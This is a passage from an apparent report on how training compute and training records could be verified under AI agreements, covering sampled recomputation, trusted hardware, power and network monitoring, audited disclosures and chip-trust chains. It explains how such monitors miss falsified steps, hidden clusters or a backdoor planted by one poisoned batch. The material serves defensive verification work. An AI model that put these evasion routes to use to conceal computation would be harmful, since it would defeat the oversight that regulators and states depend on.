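Su and colleagues tested the method on language and image models, including the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. Even before they widened the limits, the method rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. When they reused widened limits with different data, settings or chips, it rejected at most 1.1%. They then falsified 200 of 1,000 intervals by leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, lowering the numerical precision or altering the data. The mildest change to the data replaced one word fragment with a neighbouring one. The committee's test caught all 200 falsified intervals.

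A harder test assumed an attacker who knows the limits and tries to make the model give chosen wrong answers. The attack changed 86% of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B without the limits, but none when the attacker had to stay within them. A proof-of-learning check based on a single distance let every such attack on this model succeed when the intervals were 2,000 steps long. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem either, since a similar attack changed all ten of its targets while moving overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

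For a run of a million steps that trains about 25 million of the model's parameters, saving the weights every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from about 100 TB to 50 GB. Su and colleagues estimate that if a committee of five checks 5% of the intervals between saves, all the extra work increases computation by 14.3%. They also estimate that exact replay with a rounding log would require 4.75 times as much extra computation and more than 1,000 times as much storage.

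The test can catch a falsified interval only if the draw selects it. The run has 500 intervals and the committee checks 25, so a provider that falsifies one has a 95% chance of escaping detection. The system relies on a deposit to deter cheating, but the deposit for this run would be about $490, far too little to deter a government. The committee also sees the data and the weights, which few frontier developers would accept.

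### Random checks while the run continues

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, certify that a developer used differential privacy to protect the people whose records it trained on. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the result. During training, the developer clips each record's gradient to a maximum size and adds random noise to the total. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a developer has a reason to leave it out and claim to have added it.

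The system divides the work between an ordinary AI chip and a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor. The AI chip computes and clips the gradients, then sends their average to the trusted environment. The trusted environment then decides secretly and at random whether to check the average by recomputing it, which it does in one step out of ten. At every step, it also adds the noise and updates the official copy of the weights. Training continues while the checks run in the background, but the trusted environment signs a certificate only if all of them pass.

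In honest runs, the differences are usually tiny, but clipping can magnify them when a gradient is very close to the maximum size. A single tolerance would therefore either stop some honest runs or be loose enough for a cheater to exploit at every step. Ge and colleagues' method instead adds up the small differences found in the checks and stops the run if the total exceeds a limit. If one difference is unusually large, the trusted environment repeats the calculation with 64-bit numbers. It accepts the step if the two results are close enough, but allows only a limited number of these exceptions.

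Each false step has a 10% chance of a check, so the chance of catching at least one of M false steps is

1 − 0.9^M

This gives a 65% chance of detection for 10 false steps and 99.5% for 50. The team tolerates fewer than 50 because the attacks they tried gained less than one percentage point of accuracy or quality score from them on all but one task. The same tolerance would be risky for a rule about dangerous data. Seddik and colleagues found that one poisoned batch can be enough to plant a backdoor, and this check would miss a single false step 90% of the time. Clipping would limit the effect of that step but might not remove it.

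On language tasks, the system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than the same private training without checks. Running everything in the trusted environment took 8 to 9.2 times as long. The tests used one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 and models of up to about 355 million parameters, and the team trained only small add-ons to these models.

This design could also help verify that training stayed within a compute limit. Since the trusted environment applies every update, it can count exactly how many steps produced the final weights. It could then use the standard formula to calculate the training compute from that count, the model's size and the number of tokens in each batch. The result would leave out any earlier training of the starting model.

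### How the prototypes compare

| System | Largest language model and data | Hardware | Who signs or commits | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | None; small TensorFlow jobs | One RTX 3060 | The platform, with one key | 0.4 seconds a job |
| VerifiableFL | 124 million parameters; 100 million tokens | Four H100s with AMD processors | Virtual security chip | Under 12% |
| AFTUNE | 14 billion parameters; 2,048 samples | RTX PRO 6000s with Intel processors | The cloud provider | 11–28% for the largest model, before checks |
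| OVIG | 4 billion parameters, most of them frozen; public instruction data | Ten types of AI chip | The provider, on a blockchain | 14.3% (estimate) |
| Certified private training | About 355 million parameters, most of them frozen; one pass through standard datasets | One RTX PRO 6000 with a 64-CPU AMD virtual machine | Trusted execution environment | 4.4–14.9% on language tasks |

All five can show that a record is authentic, provided the keys stay secret or nobody can alter the blockchain. They differ more on the other three questions:

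| System | Is the record accurate? | Is it complete? | Does it fit a rule on data or compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | If the operator is honest and its servers are secure | For one job | Identifies the dataset; does not judge it |
| VerifiableFL | If the isolated environments work as intended | For every round after the first shared model | Can show that an approved filter ran |
| AFTUNE | Probably, if the sampled blocks pass | From the base model to the fine-tuned one | Can tie the run to the customer's dataset |
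| OVIG | Probably, if the sampled intervals pass | From the declared starting weights to the final ones | Checks the declared data and number of steps |
| Certified private training | Probably, if the sampled steps pass | For every update in the run | Built for privacy; could also count steps |

None of them can show what else a developer did with its chips, so selective reporting remains possible.

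### The distance to a frontier run

AFTUNE's 14-billion-parameter model is the largest in these tests, and the largest Llama 3 model is 29 times its size. The gap in training compute is far wider. If AFTUNE's 2,048 samples had 500 tokens each, fine-tuning took less than 10^17 FLOP by the standard formula. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3 model, about 400 million times as much. VerifiableFL's GPT-2 job used more compute than AFTUNE's, but four H100s at full speed for its 2.4 hours of training could have performed at most 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of Meta's total.

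AFTUNE's percentage overhead was lower for the 14-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion one, which is somewhat encouraging. This is because the work of hashing grows more slowly with model size than the work of training. The amount of storage needed is more worrying. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, each outputting 16,384 numbers per token. With blocks of four layers, AFTUNE would save about 2.2 MB per token, or 34 million TB for the whole training run. The developer could save less and recreate the missing results for each check, but the recreated results would have to match the original hashes, which again requires repeating the computation exactly.

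OVIG would need far less storage, but its committee would need enormous computers. At the pace of Meta's run, 16,000 chips would take more than two and a half hours to complete the 2,000 steps in one interval. Each of the five committee members would need a similar cluster for that long to check the interval, or much more time on a smaller one. Shorter intervals would reduce the work per check but increase the storage.

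The private-training system has a similar problem with ordinary processors. Its trusted environment was 8 to 9.2 times slower than one AI chip, so checking a tenth of the steps occupies a 64-CPU machine for most of the run. At the same ratio, a cluster of 16,000 AI chips would need roughly 13,000 to 15,000 of these machines. Checking fewer steps would require fewer machines and still be enough to catch a developer who cheats on thousands of steps.

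None of the experiments covers reinforcement learning, a mixture-of-experts model or a single model split across many servers. Frontier developers use all three, and each adds traffic or random choices that a verifier would have to reproduce.

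## Checking records against outside measurements and company accounts

A valid signature on one training record doesn't show whether there were other runs that nobody recorded. To rule out such runs, the verifier needs a measure of the developer's computing that is independent of the records, such as the number of chips, their electricity use, the data leaving the building or the bills the company paid. Compute accounting compares that measure with the total in the records.

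### What an unexplained 8% could hide

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, about the same as an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Over 90 days, the chips provide 216 million chip-hours. The developer's signed records add up to 3.58 × 10^26 FLOP. To compare the two figures, the verifier has to convert operations into chip-hours, for which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives this formula:

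chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 50% utilisation, each chip performs 1.8 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the declared work accounts for about 199 million chip-hours, or 92% of the total. The remaining 8% is about 17 million chip-hours, equivalent to 8,000 chips running for the whole 90 days. Those chips could perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at the same speed, which is three times the EU's threshold and about four-fifths of the compute used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

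The gap may have a harmless explanation, since some chips break down, are kept as spares or sit in new racks that haven't been switched on yet. The verifier therefore needs evidence that idle chips were idle, which electricity meters on each server could provide. To keep the unexplained part below 10^25 FLOP, the declared work and the proven idle time would have to cover more than 97% of the capacity.

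In a data centre with 16,000 of these chips, a gap of 8% would be only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold. An agreement should therefore state the gap it tolerates in FLOP, because a fixed percentage allows more hidden computing as data centres grow.

The estimate also depends heavily on utilisation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists measurability among compute's advantages for verification. But Baker and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to work out how fast a chip is computing, even with physical measurements, and that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. If the chips in the example reached 55% instead of 50%, the unexplained compute would be 7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the first estimate. If an honest company kept every chip busy but reached only 40%, a fifth of its chip-hours would seem to be missing.

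Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier assume the best utilisation a company could achieve in practice, then help honest companies reach it. Between rival states, that help would amount to technology transfer.

A verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from electricity use, by multiplying the energy consumed by the operations the chip performs per unit of energy. That rate changes with the type of work, the clock speed and the temperature. Recomputation also complicates the comparison. If the hardware repeated the whole forward pass, the declared total would cover only 75% of the operations it performed. The method is better suited to chips that run finished models, because they normally don't repeat operations like this.

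Another option is to check whether each chip's electricity use follows the pattern expected from its declared work, and to treat only the hours that match as accounted for.

Because of these uncertainties, Baker and colleagues think outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. An agreement is most likely to be able to tolerate it in the early years, before dangerous capabilities require much less compute.

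### Known chips and unknown chips

Compute accounting can cover only the chips that a verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work on known chips and undeclared clusters as separate problems. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could address both:

| Layer | Undeclared work on known chips | Unknown chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Every chip signs certificates for all its work | Chips refuse to do work that breaks the rules |
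| Network taps | Traffic between chips is compared with the declared work | Inspectors track chips from the factory until their destruction |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Measured use is compared with declared use | Tamper-proof servers refuse to do work that breaks the rules |
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence (three layers) | People inside the company reveal it | Staff, builders or suppliers reveal it |

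A cheater will do undeclared work wherever it is less likely to be detected. If a verifier has a 99% chance of detecting such work on known chips but only a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the chance of catching a careful cheater is about 50%. A cheater could also split the work between known chips and a hidden cluster, staying below the threshold for each. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting each threshold at half the overall one.

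A hidden cluster can be small by the industry's standards. The 8,000 chips in the example would be about 0.5% of the estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s that Nvidia shipped in 2024. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, but they would have to find existing ones and establish who owns them. Satellite images, company finances and suppliers' records could help, although Baker and colleagues consider these easier to evade than chip tracking.

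Large projects also involve many people who might disclose what they know. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Meta credited 529 for Llama 3. This safeguard may weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, though people will probably still build the data centres and run the companies.

### Checking declared work against electric current

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a chip's electric current reveals undeclared work. A sensor clamped to the auxiliary power supply of one Nvidia H200 took about 200,000 readings a second. Kimpson recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip trained a 168-million-parameter language model, ran the model, did work unrelated to AI or sat idle.

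Earlier detectors learned from examples of both training and other work. They identified training with 97–98% accuracy in ordinary tests, but Kimpson reports that detection fell as low as 43% for one disguise they had not learned to recognise. The new method needs recordings only of the operator's declared work, which in the experiment was generating text, reading prompts and idling. Software learns the usual patterns in the current, then scores each five-second stretch of a new recording by how unusual it is. It flags stretches that score above a threshold set using separate recordings of declared work.

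To avoid reacting to every odd reading, the monitor raises an alarm only when it flags three out of five successive stretches, which start a second apart. The main results were:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Training disguised in five different ways | At least 99.9% of stretches flagged |
| Declared text generation | 0.6% of stretches wrongly flagged |
| Declared idling | 0.1% of stretches wrongly flagged |
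| 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes | All detected, with a median delay of 3 seconds |
| 8.8 hours of declared work | One false alarm |

The detection rates are impressive, but the false-alarm rate is much less certain. The chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. There were no false alarms while it generated text, but that is too little time to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be far too many for a large data centre, because 100,000 chips with their own monitors would send the verifier more than 11,000 an hour.

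The method also depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson omitted idle periods from them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A verifier would notice that failure, but if the operator manages to run training during the reference recordings, the monitor can later miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles what an operator might hide. They should also record over several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

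The experiment covered one chip and one small model. A company that serves many models would have to declare and record every kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a longer list of declared work. The simulated cheater also did not adapt to the detector. The five disguises tested did not include the one that had most weakened earlier detectors.

An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Unrelated scientific computing can set it off, and a training program that threw away all its updates also did. The monitor doesn't count operations, but it could help with compute accounting by showing which chip-hours match the declared work. Kimpson also cites related research with Baker and Graham, which found that power measurements limit how much compute could be hidden much more tightly if the verifier can repeat the declared work.

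### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

A secret training run is of little use to a developer who can't get the results out. The network taps described earlier rely on this idea. Cankaya and colleagues presented them at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps can be added to any existing AI data centre, unlike security features that manufacturers have to build into the chips.

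The taps would typically sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. They hash the traffic and release messages on a fixed schedule, so that the timing of the messages carries as little information as possible. The developer keeps the contents of the traffic for as long as the agreement requires.

When the verifier picks a hash to check, the developer sends the matching data to a closed facility, which repeats the computation. If 0.1% of the records are false, the probability that 3,200 random checks miss all of them is 0.999^3200, or about 4%, which gives the 96% chance of detection mentioned earlier. If only 0.01% are false, the same number of checks has a 27% chance of finding at least one.

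False records can contain a lot of data even if they make up only 0.1% of a data centre's traffic. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, with about 200 bytes of packaging around each token. At full capacity, it would send out about 6,900 TB a day. If 0.1% of that were false, the false records would total 6.9 TB, nearly seven times the size of a 1 TB model. If all records were the same size and 1 TB of a day's traffic were false, a verifier would need to check about 21,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

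The taps can't show how much computing happens inside the data centre, and some hidden work might produce a useful result small enough to escape notice. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend combining the taps with other checks, such as compute accounting and taps on the internal network. According to Baker and colleagues, capturing all the traffic between chips would require changing hardware close to the chips, some of which is proprietary. The design also relies on the tapped cables being the only route for data out of the building, so someone has to guard against hidden connections.

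### Accounts of how companies use their compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls for AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors, ideally with government support, would verify the reports, and this check could begin with ordinary company logs. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, made the proposal so that companies could prove they are deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI.

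Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the details a week later, on November 17. Each company would keep a database of all its computing, measured in chip-hours. Every entry would give the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Other details depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Additional metadata |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it |
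| Serving customers | Model; number of tokens; transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not keep it; whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | The same, plus links to any AI research jobs the model launched |
| Monitoring for misuse and other problems | Model; number of tokens; transcript, where the company may keep it; links to the work it monitored |

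The field showing whether an output is used for training would be especially useful alongside a signed training record, because a device beside the chip cannot distinguish private synthetic data from safety tests.

The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves AI capabilities from work that doesn't. In one example disclosure, capabilities research and development accounts for 64% of the compute, serving customers for 19%, and idle chips for 7%. An idle share of that size would explain most of the missing 8% in the earlier example.

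Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish a disclosure about every two weeks. It would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects the company had classified as not improving capabilities. At first, companies could publish it as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want it to move soon to financial disclosures or new regulation, where misreporting would carry heavier penalties.

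Lifland gives the auditor two tasks, checking that the computing the auditor can see matches the company's claims and checking that the company has no hidden computing elsewhere. An auditor could do the first by comparing the database with chip inventories and electricity use, but the second would require the methods for finding unknown chips.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, though this figure is projected rather than measured in real audits. Their greatest concerns include companies using outside computing and misclassifying capabilities research, either of which could happen without an outright lie. In the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are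 not very confident in any particular detail.

An error of 6% would be acceptable for some rules, such as the cap Larsen and Dean discuss, which would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might use 21%, which would still be a large reduction from 64%. But in the data centre with 100,000 chips, 6% is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP over three months, so the audit could not rule out a secret run above 10^25 FLOP.

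The quality of the auditors matters too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A disclosure meant to persuade a rival government would need assurance close to the highest level.

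No company appears to have adopted the audited disclosures so far. The closest example is a snapshot that Anthropic published in September 2026 of how it had used its computing resources from July 13 to 20. Anthropic took the measurements itself. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that safety received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the part of that research led by AI. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* describes the same figures as the share of the company's computing resources dedicated to safety monitoring. These are different claims, and a standard format would make such confusion less likely.

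Company finances provide another check on the total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of this, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. An undeclared 8% of the $8.95 billion would be about $700 million, which would be hard to leave out of audited accounts. But an auditor who confirmed the payments would still not know what the chips computed. Anthropic pools its compute across all types of work and has not disclosed how it divides the cost between them.

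### Assurance and secrecy

More thorough checks can expose more of what a company or government wants to keep secret. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, compares the problem to the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered three. Each inspection would have provided some assurance, but also an opportunity to spy. The negotiators could not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

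AI data centres raise the same conflict because one cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how busy they are and how they are connected. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Even a series of summary figures could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could later use better AI to learn more from the stored figures.

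The article therefore argues that monitoring systems need "filterability", meaning that they should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It says that whether this is possible against a hostile state "remains conjecture".

Hashing meets part of this requirement because the verifier receives only hashes and the developer can confirm this. The developer has to produce the underlying data only for records the verifier picks, and only inside the closed facility.

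Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of such a facility. The verifier supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The developer supervises the work and controls what leaves the building, perhaps letting out only the word "pass" or "fail". In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the facility likewise produces only a disclosure in a format both sides agreed on beforehand.

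These measures protect models, data and code well if the facility is secure. They do less to prevent people from drawing inferences from the results. With a public breakdown every two weeks, competitors would know whenever a company moved a large share of its chips from research to customers. A receipt that gives only an upper limit on one model's compute would reveal much less, but it would not account for the rest of the company's chips.

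False alarms may also force an honest company to open further records to clear itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that deterrence weakens if a cheater can dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, but that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. It calls for both sides to test the system for common false alarms and agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure and investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar progression from requests for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and, if necessary, a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

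## How far the signing hardware and keys can be trusted

A signed record helps an investigator only if the signature is trustworthy. The private key that produces the signature is inside a chip that the developer may own and could take apart. Trusting the signature also means trusting the people who made the chip, wrote its software and vouched for its key.

### One signature traced to its root

Suppose a chip signs the statement "3.9 × 10^19 operations in this session". A regulator can trace that signature back through five links:

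| Link | What it should establish | Who has to be honest or competent |
|---|---|---|
| Key placed in the chip at manufacture | Only this chip can make this signature | The chipmaker and its factory, which must not keep or leak a copy |
| Maker's certificate | The matching public key belongs to a genuine chip | Whoever guards the maker's certificate-signing key |
| Secure boot | The chip started with firmware that the maker had signed | The maker's programmers; whoever guards the firmware-signing key |
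| Measured code | The hash of the code matches a published reference value | Whoever publishes the reference values; the auditors who read the code |
| Signed statement | The measured program produced this figure | The authors of the counting program; whoever protects the chip from its owner |

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes how the company's Blackwell chips sign reports on their own state. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. The chip signs a report before a protected job receives any secrets. A checking service combines the report with measurements from the server's main processor and compares them with reference values for known good versions. If they match, the customer can release secrets such as the key that decrypts a model.

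Petrie and Aarne explain that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory, and the chip refuses firmware older than that version. Without it, a developer could reinstall an old version that had a known flaw but a valid signature.

Almost every link in the chain of trust depends on Nvidia, which makes the chips and runs the services that check their reports, supply the reference values and give the status of certificates. A bank worried about its cloud provider may be happy to rely on Nvidia, but a foreign government has more reason to hesitate. Anyone who controlled Nvidia's signing keys and reference values could approve firmware that reports false counts, and every check would still pass.

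Attestation also reveals very little about the training data. Nvidia describes it as typically a one-time event at startup, so it can show that a genuine chip started the right program, but not what data the program read over the following weeks.

Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on this gap when Petrie and Aarne wrote. In EQTY Lab's approach, the hardware keys of the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start, together with a new session key. The session key signs any data or code loaded later. An auditor who has the full logs can check that the stated software ran on the stated data. But the developer could train on the same chips at another time without that software, leaving no signed record of that work.

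### What current AI chips can attest to

Confidential computing is the industry's name for running a job in a trusted execution environment. To produce a record of a large training run this way, the protection has to extend across many chips. Nvidia's has grown quickly:

| Nvidia system | Chips protected together | Links between those chips |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard mode | 1 | None |
| Hopper, eight-chip mode | 8 | Not encrypted |
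| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Inside the protected domain |

In August 2025, Blackwell was still limited to one chip per confidential virtual machine, the isolated software environment in which a customer's job runs (Nvidia, 2025). Only the older Hopper chips could run in groups of eight, and Nvidia had removed the encryption between them to improve performance. Eight Blackwell chips can now work together over encrypted links. In Nvidia's tests on a B300 server, confidential computing slowed a large language model by 1% to 7.5%. The model was answering prompts, so the tests do not show how much training would slow down.

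Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain containing 72 AI chips, 36 main processors and the connections between them. Nvidia calls it the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack.

A frontier training run needs many racks. The 16,000 chips that Meta used for Llama 3 would fill 2,000 eight-chip servers or 223 racks of 72 chips. A verifier would have to confirm that all of these machines belonged to the same run and that nobody had altered the traffic between them. In August 2025, Nvidia listed confidential computing as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, a feature that large clusters use to exchange data quickly by letting network cards move data directly to and from an AI chip's memory. In the eight-chip Hopper mode, users also had to shut down and restart the virtual machine to get new encryption keys, which would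 be awkward during a run that lasts months.

Nvidia has since been working on protection across several servers. Two of its engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), gave a talk on the company's solution in June 2026. Their abstract lists unsolved problems, such as attesting dozens of chips, processors and switches as one trusted system. The system has to bind these parts together so that an attacker cannot substitute a different part or present another machine's genuine answer as coming from this system. None of these documents reports a confidential training run on thousands of chips.

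Confidential computing mainly protects a customer's data and models from whoever runs the server, whereas a verifier needs to protect the operation count from a developer who may own the server and can work on it unsupervised for months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

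Outsiders have trouble judging the existing protection. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a search for security weaknesses, and the researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. But only one component, a driver module, was open source, and they had to infer how some of the others worked. Petrie and Aarne add that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in processors' trusted environments that attackers can exploit without physical tampering.

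Petrie and Aarne think such software may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. For agreements between states, they would use it as a stopgap while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware, and combine it with seals, outside sensors and intelligence work.

### Enclosures that show tampering and enclosures that react to it

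A tamper-evident enclosure shows signs that someone has opened it. Nuclear inspectors use seals and round-the-clock cameras for this purpose, and data centres typically already have the cameras. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion and acts on it. Its sensors might monitor a mesh of fine conductors in the walls, with a battery to keep them working if the power fails. If someone breaks the mesh, the device can erase its keys or permanently disable the chip.

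Petrie and Aarne also describe an option between the two, in which the device derives its secret key from physical properties of the enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, so the device can no longer reproduce the key. This option doesn't need a battery, but it may take seconds to work, which could be too slow to stop some attacks.

Tamper evidence is enough for verifying training records, because they are claims about the past. If an inspector finds a broken enclosure, the verifier can reject the records from that chip and treat the damage as a possible violation. But it would not stop a developer who had promised never to exceed 10^25 FLOP from breaking open the enclosures, disabling the guarantee processors and starting a larger run. The model might be finished before inspectors saw the damage. To prevent that, the chip would have to stop working as soon as someone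 interfered with it.

Tamper evidence works best when a cheater has to alter many chips. Suppose a developer must tamper with 8,000 of its 100,000 chips to hide a training run. If inspectors examine 60 chips at random and can recognise tampering, they have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

Inspections are much less likely to catch a developer who needs only one key. A single stolen key could sign a false receipt for an entire run, and 60 inspections have only a 0.06% chance of including the chip it came from. A verifier could reduce this risk by requiring many chips, chosen at random after the run, to sign the same total. An honest developer could do this easily, because chips that share their updates end up with nearly the same log. The interval between inspections also matters, because a broken seal found at a yearly visit casts doubt on up to a year of records.

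The practical problems are mostly heat and repairs. One of Nvidia's B200 chips gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through or conduct heat through its walls. If a whole rack shares one enclosure, Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack can keep working without anyone opening the enclosure.

The strongest existing enclosures protect small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest physical-security rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still believe that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

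### How strong the protection has to be

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that the necessary protection depends on the attacker and distinguishes three tiers:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Aim of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies trying to avoid costs or reporting | Mostly through software, such as modified firmware or disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
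| Well-funded groups other than states | Physical attacks on selected devices, with commercially available equipment | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| States | Laboratory attacks on individual chips; flaws added during design, manufacture or packaging | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

Existing techniques can deal with most first-tier attacks if chipmakers apply them properly. Physical attacks are harder to stop, but Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. The proposed standard is therefore tamper evidence, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors cannot physically stop a country from misusing nuclear material, but they try to ensure that misuse leaves traces.

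That is a reasonable standard for attacks on finished chips. It gives much less protection against a hidden flaw built into an entire production run, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states. If the chip was compromised before it went into the enclosure, the seal will stay intact and every inspection will find nothing wrong.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) later applied a similar analysis to 20 mechanisms that govern how companies run finished models, and separated attackers by role as well as capability. It found none of the mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The paper does not rate training records, but they face a similar difficulty when the state under inspection owns the chips.

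### Whether rival states could trust the same chip

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check chips from design through manufacture and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey in support of network taps that need no shared trusted processor, and they list some of the dangers it covers. For example, a design block bought from another company may contain a hidden flaw, or someone may substitute a different piece of silicon during packaging. Software updates cannot remove such flaws once the chips are in use.

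Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose failure would do the most harm. Neutral authorities would carry out the verification, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their trade secrets.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how those layers could work for guarantee processors. Manufacturing machines could be locked to one design unless a representative of an international body permitted another. That body would watch production through cameras, in addition to the scans of finished chips described earlier. Security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices and try to break them. To get a flawed batch through, an attacker would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, rig the random selection that assigns chips to testing sites, and control one of those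 sites. Even then, a randomly sampled chip could expose the flaw.

These checks compare the finished chip with its design, so a chip that faithfully reproduced a flawed design would pass them. Publishing the design lets outsiders look for such flaws. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits users configure after manufacture. The parties could choose among several equivalent configurations, which would make it harder for a factory to know where to hide a flaw.

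All this might be feasible for a small, dedicated processor but would be far harder for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a proprietary design. A signature from a current AI chip is therefore weak evidence by itself between rival states, so a verifier would need to compare the record with measurements that do not depend on that chip.

### Who controls updates and keys

Whoever can update a guarantee processor can change what it reports. On most devices, only the manufacturer signs updates. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor install an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. The processor would hash the new firmware, check each signature against its list of public keys, and count the valid ones, ignoring duplicates.

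With seven parties and a threshold of five, an attacker would need five keys to install false firmware, and any three parties could block an update by refusing to sign. In general:

parties needed to approve = k

parties needed to block = n − k + 1

The two numbers always add up to n + 1. A higher threshold makes abuse harder but also makes it easier for a minority to delay an urgent repair.

Petrie and Aarne would therefore set different thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while adjusting a setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures. An update could also add or remove parties or change k. The parties would probably want the highest threshold for such changes, since a temporary majority could otherwise make its control permanent.

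Secret updates are another concern. A party can prove that it signed an update by showing the signature, but to prove that it did not sign one, it would probably need hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its private key.

If someone steals a chip's key, the issuer has to revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers have to check for revocations before they accept its signatures. Records from before the theft may still be accurate, but the thief can put any date on a forgery. If the developer put each record's hash in a public log when the record was made, a verifier can keep the records logged before the theft and reject the rest. Without such a log, the issuer may have to discard good records with bad ones, much as Nikon revoked the certificates of honest photographers.

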